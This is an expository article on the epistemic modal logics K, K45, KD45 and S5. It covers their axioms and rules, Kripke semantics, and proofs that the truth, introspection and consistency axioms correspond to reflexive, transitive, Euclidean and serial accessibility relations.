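# The modal systems K, K45, KD45 and S5 for knowledge and belief, and the accessibility relations that match them

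## What is a possible-worlds model of knowledge or belief?

Epistemic logic studies what follows from the fact that somebody knows or believes something, and what a person can know about her own knowledge. K, K45, KD45 and S5 are four axiom systems in this field. Each consists of a few basic principles about knowing or believing, with rules for deriving further principles from them. Each system also has a matching class of mathematical models built out of "possible worlds". The main theorem about each system is that it proves exactly the formulas that are true in every world of every model in its class. The classes differ only in the conditions they place on the accessibility relation, which fixes the worlds that an agent considers possible. For K the relation can be anything at all, for K45 it must be transitive and Euclidean, for KD45 it must be serial as well, and for S5 it must be an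 equivalence relation.

In a possible-worlds model, a person who lacks information cannot tell which of several states of affairs, or worlds, is the actual one. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, describe a man who is walking through San Francisco in sunshine and has no information about the weather in London. The sun is shining in San Francisco in every world he considers possible, so he knows that it is. It is raining in London in some of those worlds but not in others, so he does not know whether it is raining there. If a reliable source tells him that London is sunny, he eliminates the worlds in which it is raining there, and with fewer possible worlds left, he knows more. In a poker game, the worlds are the ways the dealer could have distributed the cards, and a good player tries to eliminate as many as possible during the game.

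### The language

Formulas are built from basic propositions, p, q and so on, which stand for plain facts such as "it is raining" and have no inner structure in the logic. If φ and ψ are any formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") and Kφ ("the agent knows φ"). The other familiar connectives are abbreviations, with φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") short for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ) and φ → ψ ("if φ, then ψ") short for ¬φ ∨ ψ.

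K applies to any formula, including those that already contain K. For example, KKp means that the agent knows that she knows p, and K¬Kp means that she knows that she does not know p. The formula ¬K¬φ means that the agent does not know φ to be false, that is, she considers φ possible. To know *whether* p is to know either p or its negation, written Kp ∨ K¬p.

When there are several agents, each has its own operator, K₁, K₂ and so on. This notation can express sentences that most people find hard to follow in English. Fagin and colleagues give an example from the Watergate affair, in which Dean does not know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows of the burglary. With Dean as agent 1, Nixon as agent 2 and p for the burglary, this becomes ¬K₁¬(K₂K₁K₂p) ∧ ¬K₁¬(¬K₂K₁K₂p), which means that Dean considers both answers possible.

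*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) uses the letter K for both knowledge and belief. Context determines whether Kφ means that the agent knows φ or that she believes it. The book adds a second operator, B, only where an argument needs both notions at once.

### Worlds, arrows and truth

A model M has three parts:

- a non-empty set S of worlds;
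- the accessibility relation R, where sRt means that in world s the agent considers world t possible (in a drawing, an arrow from s to t);
- a valuation V, which fixes, for every world, which basic propositions are true there.

The worlds and the relation, without the valuation, form a *frame*, which doesn't specify what is true or false at each world. Many authors call the full model a Kripke structure, after the philosopher Saul Kripke.

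Truth is always truth at a world. The notation (M, s) ⊨ φ means that φ is true at world s of model M, and four clauses define it:

- (M, s) ⊨ p if and only if V makes p true at s;
- (M, s) ⊨ ¬φ if and only if φ is not true at s;
- (M, s) ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if φ and ψ are both true at s;
- (M, s) ⊨ Kφ if and only if (M, t) ⊨ φ for every world t with sRt.

The clause for K is the only addition to ordinary propositional logic. One evaluates formulas from the inside out, so for KKp one first finds the worlds where Kp is true.

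Whether Kφ is true at s depends only on whether φ is true at the worlds that arrows from s lead to. Unless one of those arrows leads back to s, the facts at s have no bearing on what the agent "knows" there, which is why the same clause can also model mistaken belief. If no arrow leaves s, Kφ is trivially true at s for every φ, including both p and ¬p.

### An example with rain

Let p be "it is raining", and take two worlds, s and t. It is raining in s and dry in t.

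In the *ignorance version*, the agent sits in a room without windows. She considers both worlds possible whichever one is actual, so there are four arrows: one from s to t, one from t to s, and a loop at each. Kp is false at both s and t, because Kp requires rain in both worlds, and t is dry. Since Kp is false in both worlds, KKp is false and K¬Kp is true. The agent does not know that it is raining, and she knows that she does not know. She also does not know that it is dry, because she considers the rainy world s possible.

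The *false-belief version* omits the loop at s and the arrow from t to s. The remaining arrows go from s to t and from t to itself, so in either world the agent considers only the dry one possible. Perhaps she trusts a bad forecast. Kp is false at s, because it is dry in t. KKp is false at s, because Kp is false at t. K¬Kp is true at s, because ¬Kp is true at t. These three formulas have the same truth values at s as they did for the agent without windows, but K¬p distinguishes the two versions, because it is now true in both worlds. The agent's belief that it is dry is correct in t but false in s, where it is raining. K should therefore be read as "believes" here, since nobody can know what is false.

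| Formula | Ignorance, at s | Ignorance, at t | False belief, at s | False belief, at t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | true | false |
| Kp | false | false | false | false |
| K¬p | false | false | true | true |
| KKp | false | false | false | false |
| K¬Kp | true | true | true | true |

KKp is false throughout because Kp is never true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example where Kp is true. Zoe cannot see her yard but has sharp hearing. Her hen is always clucking, and the dog never barks. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q be "there is a dog in the yard", which gives four possible worlds. Zoe can tell the worlds with a hen from those without, but she cannot tell the worlds with a dog from those without. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. The worlds accessible to her are the actual one and the one with both animals. There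 is a hen in both, so Kp is true in both, and therefore KKp is true. Zoe knows there is a hen, and she knows that she knows it. She does not know whether there is a dog, and K¬Kq is also true, meaning she knows that she does not know there is one.

Two worlds can agree on every basic fact and still be different worlds, as Fagin and colleagues show with three worlds and two agents. Let p now be "it is sunny in San Francisco", true at s and u and false at t, so that s and u agree on the basic facts. Agent 1 cannot distinguish s from t, and agent 2 cannot distinguish s from u; otherwise each can tell the worlds apart. At s, agent 2 knows that it is sunny and agent 1 does not. Agent 1 does know that agent 2 knows whether it is sunny, because agent 2 knows the weather in both s and t. But agent 2 does not know that agent 1 is ignorant, because agent 2 cannot rule out u, where agent 1 knows that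 it is sunny. If u were deleted, agent 2 would know at s that agent 1 is ignorant, so what holds at a world depends on the arrows that leave it as well as on the valuation.

### Validity

A formula is *valid in a model* if it is true at every world of that model. It is *valid on a frame* if it is valid in every model with that frame, whatever the valuation. It is *valid in a class of models* if it is valid in every model in the class.

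Kp ∨ ¬Kp is valid in the class of all models because it is an instance of "φ or not φ". K(p ∨ ¬p) is also valid, because p ∨ ¬p is true at every world, including every accessible one. Kp ∨ K¬p is not valid. It means that the agent knows whether it is raining, which is false in the version of the example where the agent doesn't know. Narrowing a class of models keeps every valid formula valid and may add new ones, because it removes models in which a formula might fail.

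A formula can be valid in a model without being valid on its frame. The third chapter of a later printing of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, *Completeness and Complexity*, contains a two-world model with the arrows of the false-belief version but with p true in both worlds. Kp → p ("if the agent knows p, then p is true") is valid in that model because p is true everywhere. If the arrows stay the same but p is true only at t, then Kp is true at s, where p is false, and Kp → p fails. Validity on a frame depends only on the arrows, so frames are the natural place to look for a match between a principle about knowledge and a property of the accessibility relation.

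### Five properties of the accessibility relation

R is *reflexive* if sRs for every world s. In a picture with two worlds, each world has an arrow to itself, whatever other arrows there are. The agent then never rules out the world she is in. *Completeness and Complexity* illustrates how reflexivity can fail with a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. If the son does take them, the actual world is not among those Fred considers possible.

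R is *symmetric* if tRs holds whenever sRt does, so that every arrow between two worlds runs both ways. Fred's case again shows how this can fail. In world s, his wife has told him that she is visiting Alice, but he has forgotten. He therefore considers possible a world t in which she told him that she was visiting her brother Bob. But she and Bob have just had a fight, so in t he would have remembered what she said and would not have considered s possible. The arrow therefore runs from s to t but not back. With a little introspection, Fred could infer that he is not in t, because he doesn't remember her saying that she was visiting Bob.

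R is *transitive* if sRt and tRu together imply sRu. In a diagram, whenever one arrow leads from s to t and another from t to u, there is also an arrow from s to u. If that arrow is missing, the agent in s rules out u, but for all she knows she is in t, where she does not rule out u.

R is *serial* if every world has at least one arrow leaving it. If there are two worlds, s and t, and the only arrow goes from s to t, then R is not serial, because no arrow leaves t. At t the agent considers no world possible, so by the clause for K the agent believes everything, including contradictions. Adding an arrow from t to either s or t itself makes R serial. Every reflexive relation is serial.

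R is *Euclidean* if sRt and sRu together imply tRu. If arrows lead from s to t and from s to u, there must be an arrow from t to u and, since t and u are interchangeable, another from u to t. The definition also applies when t and u are the same world, so t and u must each have a loop. The world s needs no loop, and no arrow has to lead back to it.

A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive is an *equivalence relation*. It divides the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Zoe's four worlds, for example, divide into two with a hen and two without. Fagin and colleagues give another example, in which two players each get one card from a pack of three, A, B and C. A player who holds A thinks either of the two deals that give her A is possible, and likewise for B and C, so for her the six possible deals fall into three pairs. The relation is an equivalence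 relation whenever "possible" means "compatible with the agent's information", although philosophers dispute whether knowledge in general works this way.

The ignorance version of the rain example has all five properties, so it is an S5 model. The false-belief version is serial, transitive and Euclidean, but it has no loop at s and no arrow from t back to s. It is therefore a KD45 model, and also a K45 model, because the conditions for K45 are weaker.

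An axiom system is *sound* for a class of models if every formula it proves is valid in that class, and *complete* if it proves every formula valid in that class. Neither property is much use alone, since a system that proved nothing would be sound and a system that proved every formula would be complete.

### Where the systems came from

Medieval logicians discussed rules for "knows", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a general system of them in Ralph Strode's *Consequences* of 1387. C. I. Lewis had worked on a symbolic logic of necessity and possibility since 1912, and he and C. H. Langford discussed S5 in *Symbolic Logic* (1932) as one of several systems for these notions, not as a logic of knowledge. G. H. von Wright proposed a formal logic of knowledge in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka, who wrote the first book on the subject, *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), originated the idea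 of explaining knowledge by the worlds an agent considers possible.

Rudolf Carnap introduced possible worlds into modal logic in the 1940s. According to the notes in Fagin and colleagues, at least seven people, including Hintikka, Arthur Prior and Richard Montague, then developed the semantics independently, and Kripke gave it its present form in 1963. Many of them also noticed that different conditions on the accessibility relation yield different principles for the operator.

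The philosophers of the 1960s argued mostly about which principles are true of knowledge. By the 1980s computer scientists and economists had taken up the subject, and they were interested in groups of agents and in how hard the reasoning is to carry out. Halpern and Moses presented an eleven-page preliminary draft, *A Guide to the Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (1985), at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The full paper, *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (1992), takes up sixty-one pages of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

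## Which axioms and rules make up K, K45, KD45 and S5?

A model determines which formulas are true at which worlds. An axiom system has formulas, called axioms, as its basic principles and does not refer to worlds. K, K45, KD45 and S5 have the same two rules and share two axioms. They differ only in which of four further axioms they include.

### The axioms

- K1 (tautologies): every tautology of propositional logic.
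- K2 (distribution): (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ. If the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then she knows ψ.
- K3 (truth): Kφ → φ. What the agent knows is true.
- K4 (positive introspection): Kφ → KKφ. If she knows something, she knows that she knows it.
- K5 (negative introspection): ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. If she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it.
- K6 (consistency): ¬K(false), where "false" abbreviates p ∧ ¬p. She does not believe a contradiction.

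The letters φ and ψ stand for any formulas whatever, so each of K2 to K5 is a pattern with infinitely many instances. Kp → KKp is an instance of K4, and so is K¬Kq → KK¬Kq. If there are several agents, each has her own copy of K2 to K6. (K₁ with a subscript is still agent 1's operator, and K1 on the line is the axiom.)

A tautology is a formula that is true on every row of its truth table. For K1, the table treats any formula of the form Kφ as a basic proposition, so Kp ∨ ¬Kp is a tautology. So is K(p ∨ q) → (Kr → K(p ∨ q)), which van Ditmarsch and colleagues obtain from p → (q → p) by substitution. Some authors prefer a short list of axioms to "all tautologies". *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic* (Wen, 2020) starts from three patterns, such as φ → (ψ → φ), from which the other tautologies follow.

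K3 is the only axiom that requires what the agent thinks to be true. In the false-belief version of the rain example, K¬p is true at s although it is raining there, so K3 fails. K4, K5 and K6 still hold.

### The rules

- Modus ponens: from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ.
- Generalization: from φ, infer Kφ.

K2 resembles modus ponens, but modus ponens is a rule for whoever is writing the proof, while K2 is a formula meaning that the agent can apply modus ponens to what she knows.

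Generalization yields formulas that K1 cannot. K(p ∨ ¬p) is valid, but it is not a tautology, because in a truth table the whole formula is a single unit that could be true or false. However, p ∨ ¬p is an instance of K1, and generalization then gives K(p ∨ ¬p). Applying the rule again gives KK(p ∨ ¬p), and so on. The agent therefore knows everything that the system proves, an idealization that philosophers call logical omniscience.

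### The systems and their names

All four systems have both rules.

| System | Axioms | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| K | K1, K2 | |
| K45 | K1, K2, K4, K5 | |
| KD45 | K1, K2, K4, K5, K6 | D45, weak S5 |
| S5 | K1, K2, K3, K4, K5 | KT45 |

The last row omits K6 because it follows from K3. *Labeled Sequent Calculus and Countermodel Construction for Justification Logics* (2014) gives the consistency axiom as K(false) → false, which is K3 with "false" in place of φ. One can therefore also get S5 by adding K3 to KD45, as *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* does. In *Normal modal logic*, Baltag and Renne (2016) describe S5 as the traditional logic of knowledge and KD45 as the traditional logic of belief. K45 is also a logic of belief, but it allows an agent to hold contradictory beliefs, as *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) points out.

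The systems' names come from an older set of axiom labels, in which K2 is K, K3 is T, K4 is 4, K5 is 5 and K6 is D. Each name lists the system's distinctive axioms, so KD45 is the system with K, D, 4 and 5. K1 and the rules get no letter because every system has them. The notes to *Completeness and Complexity* credit E. J. Lemmon with the names K and T and with this way of naming systems. The name "S5" is older and comes from Lewis. In Lemmon's scheme, S5 would be KT45, and S4, which lacks negative introspection, would be KT4. Many authors drop the initial K when other letters follow, so KT becomes T and KD45 becomes D45. *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty* (Halpern 1989) also records the name "weak S5" for KD45.

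The labels for the axioms vary from one text to the next. Halpern and Moses, in their 1985 draft, and Fagin and colleagues, in their 1995 book, label axioms K1 to K6 as A1 to A6, in the same order. *Set-Theoretic Completeness for Epistemic and Conditional Logic* (Halpern 1999) calls the tautologies Prop and starts numbering at distribution, so its K2 is the truth axiom.

| Axiom or rule | Traditional label | 1985 draft and 1995 book | Halpern, 1999 |
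|---|---|---|---|
| K1, tautologies | varies (P, CL, Taut) | A1 | Prop |
| K2, distribution | K | A2 | K1 |
| K3, truth | T | A3 | K2 |
| K4, positive introspection | 4 | A4 | K3 |
| K5, negative introspection | 5 | A5 | K4 |
| K6, consistency | D | A6 | not used |
| Modus ponens | MP | R1 | MP |
| Generalization | Nec or RN | R2 | Gen |

The 1999 paper also uses the labels A1 to A5, but for properties of an operation on sets of worlds, and its A2 is the counterpart of the truth axiom. "K4" and "K5" are names of systems as well as axioms. When Wen discusses K5, he means the whole system formed by adding negative introspection to system K.

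### A proof, line by line

A proof of a formula is a finite sequence of formulas that ends with that formula, in which each one is an instance of an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones. A formula is provable in a system if it has a proof there. *Completeness and Complexity* illustrates the definition with a proof of K(p ∧ q) → Kp, which means that an agent who knows that p and q are both true knows that p is true. The proof uses only the axioms of system K, so it is also a proof in the other three systems.

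1. (p ∧ q) → p, by K1.
2. K((p ∧ q) → p), from line 1 by generalization.
3. (K(p ∧ q) ∧ K((p ∧ q) → p)) → Kp, by K2.
4. [(K(p ∧ q) ∧ K((p ∧ q) → p)) → Kp] → [K((p ∧ q) → p) → (K(p ∧ q) → Kp)], by K1.
5. K((p ∧ q) → p) → (K(p ∧ q) → Kp), from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
6. K(p ∧ q) → Kp, from lines 2 and 5 by modus ponens.

Line 1 is a fact of propositional logic, and in line 2 the agent knows this fact. Line 3 is K2 with p ∧ q for φ and p for ψ. Its conclusion is Kp, as required, but it has two conditions where the target formula has one. The remaining lines remove the extra condition, which line 2 has shown to hold. Line 4 is an instance of the tautology ((a ∧ b) → c) → (b → (a → c)). Line 5 is the second half of line 4, which follows by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4. Line 6 then removes the extra condition by modus ponens from lines 2 and 5.

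The proof is shorter if K2 is written as K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), the form Baltag and Renne use, which is equivalent by propositional logic. Line 5 is then itself an axiom, so lines 3 and 4 are unnecessary and the proof has four lines.

The same argument shows that whenever a system proves φ → ψ, it also proves Kφ → Kψ. The converse for conjunction, Kp → (Kq → K(p ∧ q)), follows from the tautology p → (q → (p ∧ q)) by generalizing and then applying K2 twice. Knowing a conjunction is therefore the same as knowing both of its parts. But an agent can know that "p or q" is true without knowing either part, as the example of the windowless room showed.

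### Why generalization applies only to what one has proved

The rule "From φ, infer Kφ" applies only when φ is already a line in a proof, and is therefore provable. "It is raining" is not provable in any of the four systems, so the rule does not allow the step from "it is raining" to "the agent knows that it is raining".

The rule does not yield the formula φ → Kφ either. In the ignorance version of the rain example, p is true at s and Kp is false there, so p → Kp is false at s. That model is an S5 model, so it belongs to the class for each of the four systems. Since the systems are sound, none of them proves p → Kp. If φ → Kφ were added as an axiom, KD45 and S5 would both prove that Kφ is equivalent to φ for every φ, which would make the operator K redundant.

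Modus ponens preserves truth at each world. If φ and φ → ψ are both true at a world, then ψ is true there too. Generalization does not, as the rain example shows, but it does preserve truth throughout a model. If φ is true at every world, then it is true at every accessible world, so Kφ is true at every world too. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi generalize this distinction in *What is an inference rule?*, separating "truth inference", which goes from the truth of a premise to the truth of a conclusion, from "validity inference", which goes from validity to validity. Modus ponens is sound for both kinds of inference, and generalization only for validity inference.

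### The deduction theorem

In propositional logic, the usual way to prove φ → ψ is to assume φ and derive ψ. The deduction theorem justifies this: if ψ can be derived with φ as an extra premise, then φ → ψ is provable without that premise. *Completeness and Complexity* notes that the theorem fails for system K. With p as a premise, one application of generalization gives Kp, but p → Kp is not provable.

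The standard proof of the deduction theorem fails at the generalization rule. The proof takes a derivation from φ and replaces each line χ with φ → χ. If χ is an axiom, φ → χ follows by propositional logic. If χ is φ itself, the replacement is φ → φ. If χ came by modus ponens from θ and θ → χ, then φ → χ follows from φ → θ and φ → (θ → χ). But if the line is Kχ and came from χ by generalization, we must derive φ → Kχ from φ → χ. Generalization and the axioms give only Kφ → Kχ, which is not enough because φ does not imply Kφ.

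An exercise in the same chapter makes the deduction theorem hold by dropping the generalization rule. Its variant of system K has modus ponens as its only rule, but any axiom preceded by any number of K's is also an axiom, so K(p ∨ ¬p) and KK(p ∨ ¬p) are axioms. The variant proves the same formulas as the original system, because Kφ is still provable whenever φ is. If φ is an axiom, so is Kφ, and if φ follows by modus ponens from θ and θ → φ, then Kφ follows by K2 from Kθ and K(θ → φ).

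Hakli and Negri (2011), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, argue that the theorem does not fail. They attribute the apparent failure to a faulty notion of derivation from assumptions, and they restrict generalization to formulas that do not depend on any assumption. First-order logic has long had a similar restriction, under which one cannot conclude that every number is even from the assumption that x is even. With this restriction, Kp no longer follows from the assumption p, and they prove the deduction theorem in its usual form.

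Wen counts six ways the literature handles premises and proves that three of them are equivalent. One is the restricted rule. Another is the system with K's in front of its axioms, which Wen says no modal logic textbook adopts, although Fagin and colleagues set it as an exercise. The third, the most popular, defines "ψ follows from φ" to mean that φ → ψ is provable. Wen remarks that this definition makes the deduction theorem true but useless, because one can no longer prove φ → ψ by assuming φ.

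Much of this dispute is over what a premise is. The unrestricted rule is correct if a premise must be true at every world of the model, but incorrect if it need only be true at the actual world, which is what people usually mean when they reason from an assumption. The same formulas are provable from no premises either way, and soundness and completeness, as defined for these systems, concern only those formulas.

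A weaker deduction theorem still holds with the unrestricted rule. If a derivation of ψ from φ uses generalization at most n times, then system K proves that φ, Kφ, KKφ and so on, up to n K's, together imply ψ. In K45 and KD45, φ and Kφ are enough, because the longer ones follow from Kφ by K4, and in S5 Kφ alone is enough. Logicians call a deduction theorem *local* when the formulas needed vary from case to case, as in system K. Such a theorem has long been known to hold whenever the operator distributes over "and" as K does. Gyenis, Molnár and Öztürk (2026), in *More on modal logics and deduction*, prove that distribution is not necessary, since the logics in which it fails badly but a deduction theorem still holds are as numerous as the real numbers.

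### Two forms of the consistency axiom

Many texts state axiom D as Kφ → ¬K¬φ instead of ¬K(false). This version means that the agent never believes both a formula and its negation. Halpern notes in the paper on certainty that the two versions are equivalent given the axioms and rules of system K.

Kφ → ¬K¬φ follows from K6, which is the axiom ¬K(false). The formula φ → (¬φ → false) is a tautology, so generalization and two uses of K2 give Kφ → (K¬φ → K(false)). This means that an agent who believes both φ and ¬φ believes a contradiction. By K6, no agent believes a contradiction, so an agent who believes φ does not believe ¬φ.

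For the converse, substituting "false" for φ in Kφ → ¬K¬φ gives K(false) → ¬K¬(false). Since ¬(false) is a tautology, K¬(false) follows by generalization, and therefore so does ¬K(false).

The equivalence assumes an ideal reasoner. Real people can hold two incompatible beliefs for years without combining them, and for them the two forms would not be equivalent. In these systems, by K2 and generalization, an agent who believes both p and ¬p also believes "false", and therefore believes every formula, since "false" implies them all. K and K45 permit this because a single world with no arrows is a model for both, as it trivially satisfies transitivity and the Euclidean condition.

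K6 also resolves G. E. Moore's puzzle about why it is odd to say "it is raining, but I do not believe that it is". The formula φ ∧ ¬Kφ is consistent, since an agent can fail to believe a truth. But if an agent believes this formula, so that K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ) holds, then she believes each half, which gives Kφ and K¬Kφ. By K4, Kφ implies KKφ, so she believes both Kφ and its negation, which K6 rules out. KD45 and S5 therefore prove ¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ). K45 does not, because it allows an agent who believes everything, including Moore's sentence.

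## What does each axiom require of the accessibility relation?

K6 rules out an agent who believes everything, because it is valid on exactly the frames where every world has at least one arrow leaving it. K3 is valid on exactly the frames where R is reflexive, K4 on exactly those where R is transitive, and K5 on exactly those where R is Euclidean. A formula *defines* a class of frames if it is valid on every frame in the class and on no others.

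Each axiom has infinitely many instances, but to check whether it is valid on a frame, we only need to look at the instance with p. If Kφ → φ fails at some world of a model, we can change the valuation so that p is true at exactly the worlds where φ was true. Kp → p then fails at the same world, and the frame hasn't changed. So if Kp → p is valid on a frame, every other instance of K3 is too, and the same goes for K4 and K5.

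### Why K2 holds on every frame

Suppose that Kφ and K(φ → ψ) are true at s, and let t be any world accessible from s. Then φ and φ → ψ are true at t, so ψ is true at t. Since t could be any accessible world, Kψ is true at s. This argument holds for any relation R, even if no world is accessible from s, because Kψ is then trivially true at s.

K2 is therefore valid on every frame, as are the tautologies of K1, so system K places no condition on the accessibility relation. Since no choice of relation can make K2 invalid, someone who objects that real people often fail to draw the consequences of what they know has to change the truth clause for the operator K or the notion of a world.

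### The four proofs

Each of the other axioms needs a proof in two directions. One direction assumes that R has the property and derives the axiom from the truth clause for K. The other is harder, because one has to find a valuation that refutes the axiom whenever R lacks the property. The same construction works for K3, K4 and K5. If the property fails, a required arrow is missing from some world x to some world y. Let p be false at y and true everywhere else. Then Kp is true at x, which has no arrow to y, but false at every world that has one.

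*K3 is valid exactly when R is reflexive.* Suppose R is reflexive and Kφ is true at s. Then φ is true at every world accessible from s, including s itself. For the converse, suppose s is not accessible from itself, and let p be false only at s. Then p is true at every world accessible from s, so Kp is true at s. But p is false at s, so Kp → p fails there. This is Fred's situation if his son does take drugs.

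*K4 is valid exactly when R is transitive.* Suppose R is transitive and Kφ is true at s. If sRt and tRu, then sRu, so φ is true at u. Hence Kφ is true at every t accessible from s, so KKφ is true at s. For the converse, suppose that sRt and tRu but not sRu, and let p be false only at u. Then Kp is true at s, since u is not accessible from s, but false at t, since tRu. So KKp is false at s, and K4 fails there because the agent knows p but considers it possible that she does not know it.

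The worlds s and u can be the same. For example, if s and t have arrows to each other but neither has an arrow to itself, R is not transitive, because transitivity would require an arrow from s to s. The same proof works, with p false only at s.

*K5 is valid exactly when R is Euclidean.* Suppose R is Euclidean and ¬Kφ is true at s. Then φ is false at some u with sRu. Let t be any world with sRt. Since R is Euclidean, tRu, so Kφ is false at t. This holds for every accessible t, so K¬Kφ is true at s. For the converse, suppose that sRt and sRu but not tRu, and let p be false only at u. Then ¬Kp is true at s, because u is accessible from s, but Kp is true at t, because u is not accessible from t. So K¬Kp is false at s. The agent at s neither knows p nor knows that she doesn't know it, so K5 fails.

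Here t and u can be the same world. Suppose a frame has two worlds and a single arrow, from s to t, and p is false only at t. At s the agent does not know p. At t she considers no world possible, so Kp is trivially true there. K5 therefore fails at s. Adding an arrow from t to itself makes K5 valid on the frame.

*K6 is valid exactly when R is serial.* K(false) is true at s exactly when "false" is true at every world accessible from s. Since "false" is true nowhere, K(false) is true at s exactly when no world is accessible from s. So ¬K(false) is true at s exactly when some world is accessible from s. This equivalence holds under every valuation, so it proves both directions of the claim.

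The Open Logic Project's *Frame Definability*, a chapter of a free textbook on logic, refutes K3 and K4 with a different valuation, in which p is true at exactly the worlds accessible from x. Those worlds form the smallest set that makes Kp true at x. The largest set that does so and leaves p false at y is "everywhere except y". Any set between these two also works.

Many texts state these axioms with the operator ◊, where ◊φ is short for ¬K¬φ and means that the agent considers φ possible. Lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens' *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2021) give the conversions. Substituting ¬φ for φ in K3 gives K¬φ → ¬φ, whose contrapositive is φ → ◊φ. The substitution alone converts K5 to ◊φ → K◊φ, which means that if the agent considers φ possible, she knows that she does.

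| Axiom | Form with ◊ | Property of R | What is missing if the property fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3: Kφ → φ | φ → ◊φ | reflexive | an arrow from s to s |
| K4: Kφ → KKφ | ◊◊φ → ◊φ | transitive | an arrow from s to u, although sRt and tRu |
| K5: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | ◊φ → K◊φ | Euclidean | an arrow from t to u, although sRt and sRu |
| K6: ¬K(false) | Kφ → ◊φ | serial | any arrow from s |

These conditions combine, so a frame validates all the axioms of KD45 exactly when its relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean. It validates all the axioms of S5 exactly when its relation is reflexive, transitive and Euclidean, that is, when it is an equivalence relation. If there are several agents, each agent's axioms constrain only her own relation.

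### Why the match fails for single models

The harder halves of the proofs depend on being free to choose the valuation. In a single model the valuation is fixed, and it may make an instance of an axiom true even though an arrow is missing. For example, in a model with one world, no arrows and p true, Kp → p is true although R is not reflexive. This is a weak example, because another instance of K3, K¬p → ¬p, fails in the same model. K¬p is trivially true at a world with no arrows, but ¬p is false there.

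Every instance of K3 can also be true in a model where R is not reflexive. *Completeness and Complexity* gives an example with two worlds, s and t, and arrows only from s to t and from t to itself. The only basic proposition in the language, p, is true in both worlds. Every theorem of S5 is true at both worlds, even though s has no arrow to itself.

The reason is that every formula has the same truth value at s and t. This holds for p, and if it holds for φ and ψ, it holds for ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ. It also holds for Kφ, because t is the only world accessible from either world, so Kφ is true at both if φ is true at t and false at both otherwise. Kφ therefore has the same truth value as φ at each world. In this model, K3 and K4 amount to φ → φ, and K5 amounts to ¬φ → ¬φ. K1 and K2 hold in any model, and modus ponens and generalization preserve truth throughout a model, so every theorem of S5 is true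 throughout this one.

The example works only because every formula in the language has the same truth value at both worlds. If the language had a second basic proposition q, true at t and false at s, Kq → q would fail at s. *Frame Definability* has an example with no loops at all, in which two worlds have arrows only to each other and agree on every basic proposition. Every instance of K3 is true in that example too.

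Unlike the proofs for the other three axioms, the proof for K6 does not use the valuation, so it also applies to single models. Every model in which K6 is valid is therefore serial.

If a model satisfies the S5 axioms but its relation R is not an equivalence relation, one can replace R with an equivalence relation on the same worlds without changing the truth value of any formula at any world. Proving this is an exercise in *Completeness and Complexity*. The method is to add the fewest arrows that make R reflexive, symmetric and transitive. In the two-world model, these are a loop at s and an arrow from t to s. At each world the agent now considers both worlds possible, but what she knows doesn't change because the same formulas are true at both.

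The exercise treats KD45 the same way, adding arrows until R is transitive and Euclidean. It has no corresponding step for seriality, because a world with no outgoing arrows could be given one to any world, and no choice gives the smallest serial relation. The step isn't needed, though, because a model of K6 is already serial.

One argument covers all of these cases. In a given model, call an arrow from s to t *harmless* if, for every formula φ, φ is true at t whenever Kφ is true at s. Every arrow in R is harmless, by the truth clause for K. Adding more harmless arrows never changes a truth value. It could only do so by making some true Kφ false, which would require a new arrow from a world where Kφ is true to a world where φ is false.

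Now consider the relation made up of all the harmless arrows. If K3 is valid in the model, this relation is reflexive, because φ is true at s whenever Kφ is. If K4 is valid, it is transitive. Suppose harmless arrows lead from s to t and from t to u, and Kφ is true at s. Then KKφ is true at s, so Kφ is true at t and φ is true at u. If K5 is valid, it is Euclidean. Suppose harmless arrows lead from s to both t and u, and Kφ is true at t. Then Kφ must be true at s as well, since otherwise K¬Kφ would be true at s and Kφ would be false at t. So φ is true at u. The relation of all harmless arrows therefore has the required properties, and the smallest extension of R that has them contains only harmless arrows. (The canonical model, which logicians use to prove completeness, has its arrows defined in much the same way.)

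### Sahlqvist's theorem

Reflexivity, transitivity and the other properties so far are *first-order* conditions, meaning that they quantify only over worlds, as in "for every s, sRs". It is a little surprising that the axioms match such conditions, because validity on a frame is a *second-order* notion. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true under every valuation, and a valuation assigns a set of worlds to each basic proposition, so validity quantifies over sets of worlds. For example, K3 is valid on a frame exactly when, for every world s and every set P of worlds, if P contains all the worlds accessible from s, then P contains s. *Frames*, a chapter of the textbook *Modal Logic* by Blackburn, de Rijke and Venema, remarks that the real mystery is why formulas like K3, K4 and K5 have such simple equivalents.

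This is because we only need to check one set P, the set of worlds accessible from s. It is the smallest P that contains all those worlds, so if s belongs to it, s also belongs to every larger P. Since s belongs to it exactly when sRs, the quantifier over sets is no longer needed. The same reasoning works for K5 in the form ◊p → K◊p. If p is true only at u, a world accessible from s, then ◊p is true at s, and K◊p is true at s only if every world accessible from s can also access u, which is the Euclidean condition.

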